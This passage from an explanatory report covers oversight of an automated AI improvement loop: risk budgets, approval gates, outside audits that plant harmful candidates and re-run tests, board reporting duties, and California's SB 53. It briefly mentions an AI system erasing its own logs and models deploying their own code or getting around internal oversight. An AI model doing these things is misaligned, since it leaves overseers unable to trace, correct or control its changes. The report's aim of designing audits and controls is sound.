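Anyone on either team may stop a release or restore the previous version without waiting for approval, because a delay could let a fault do more damage. Loosening a limit should always take longer than tightening one.

The NRC gives its own staff more discretion than it gives operators. When its staff review a request, they treat the risk limits as approximate and can use their judgement near the boundary. When an operator has permission to approve its own changes, the limits are strict, and any change that exceeds them must go to the NRC. The shop's gate is like the operator, so it should never promote a candidate that is even slightly over a cap, but it can pass the case to someone with the authority to decide.

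Disagreements about the budget go to the chief technology officer in Thurgood's example policy at Google. That may work well for downtime, which the company can measure. For the shop's loop, a technology officer under pressure to show results from AI may not be impartial. The finance director pays for the mistakes, so has better incentives, but will need the evaluation team to explain the evidence.

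A refill should require a written request that gives the reason, the amount and the new total over ten years. The finance director should also see the actual losses so far and know whether the proposer is still producing good candidates. If the loop used up its budget by testing 60 useless changes, a refill would mostly go to testing more useless changes.

The shop should also review the budget's size on a fixed date, not only when someone wants more. Thurgood's policy sets its next review for a little under a year after approval. Similarly, a manufacturer with an FDA-authorised change plan can make the changes in the plan on its own, but it generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself.

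### Outside audit and the board's duties

An outside auditor can check parts of the system that the shop's own teams might overlook or prefer not to examine. The auditor should confirm that the proposer's account can't reach the protected layer, and that the shop recorded each charge before it saw the test result. The auditor could also plant a few harmful candidates to see whether the gate and the reviewers stop them, and should repeat some tests from the stored conversations and compare the results with the ledger.

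A small sample finds widespread problems but can easily miss a single one. If the auditor repeats 20 of the quarter's 82 tests and one entry is false, the chance of finding it is 24%. If five are false, the chance of finding at least one is 76%. The auditor should repeat all ten tests for the refund tool, because one false entry there could matter a great deal.

The board of directors needs enough information to notice when these controls fail. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards of companies using self-improving AI may already have a legal duty to obtain it. In Delaware, where many US companies are registered, directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports major risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Senior officers have a similar duty in their own areas. For example, a technology officer who learns that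 an AI system has begun to erase its logs has to tell the board.

The article singles out design choices that make oversight impossible, such as turning off permanent logs to save computing power or letting a model deploy its own code without a second approval. It recommends human approval for sensitive actions, a sandbox, and logs that nobody can alter. It also says directors should ask whether the system can change its own code or training between releases without human review of each important change, and whether the company could reconstruct those changes afterwards.

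The legal argument is untested. Stanford Law School acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as a risk of this kind. Plaintiffs must also prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. Delaware's courts dismissed a similar case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to attack its customers. The shop's loop may not meet the article's definition of self-improvement, because it rewrites the support agent and not the proposer. It would come closer if the shop let the proposer rewrite itself with little human review.

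Whatever the law requires, a short quarterly report would let the board judge the loop. It should state how much of the budget was used, the actual losses, any refills and who approved them, and the auditor's findings. It should also list every exception to a hard rule, even if no harm followed.

California's SB 53 sets more specific duties for developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, according to a Stanford Law School article. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, including in self-improvement experiments before public release. As the article describes them,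 these duties concern assessment and disclosure, so each developer still has to decide how much total risk its internal changes may add.
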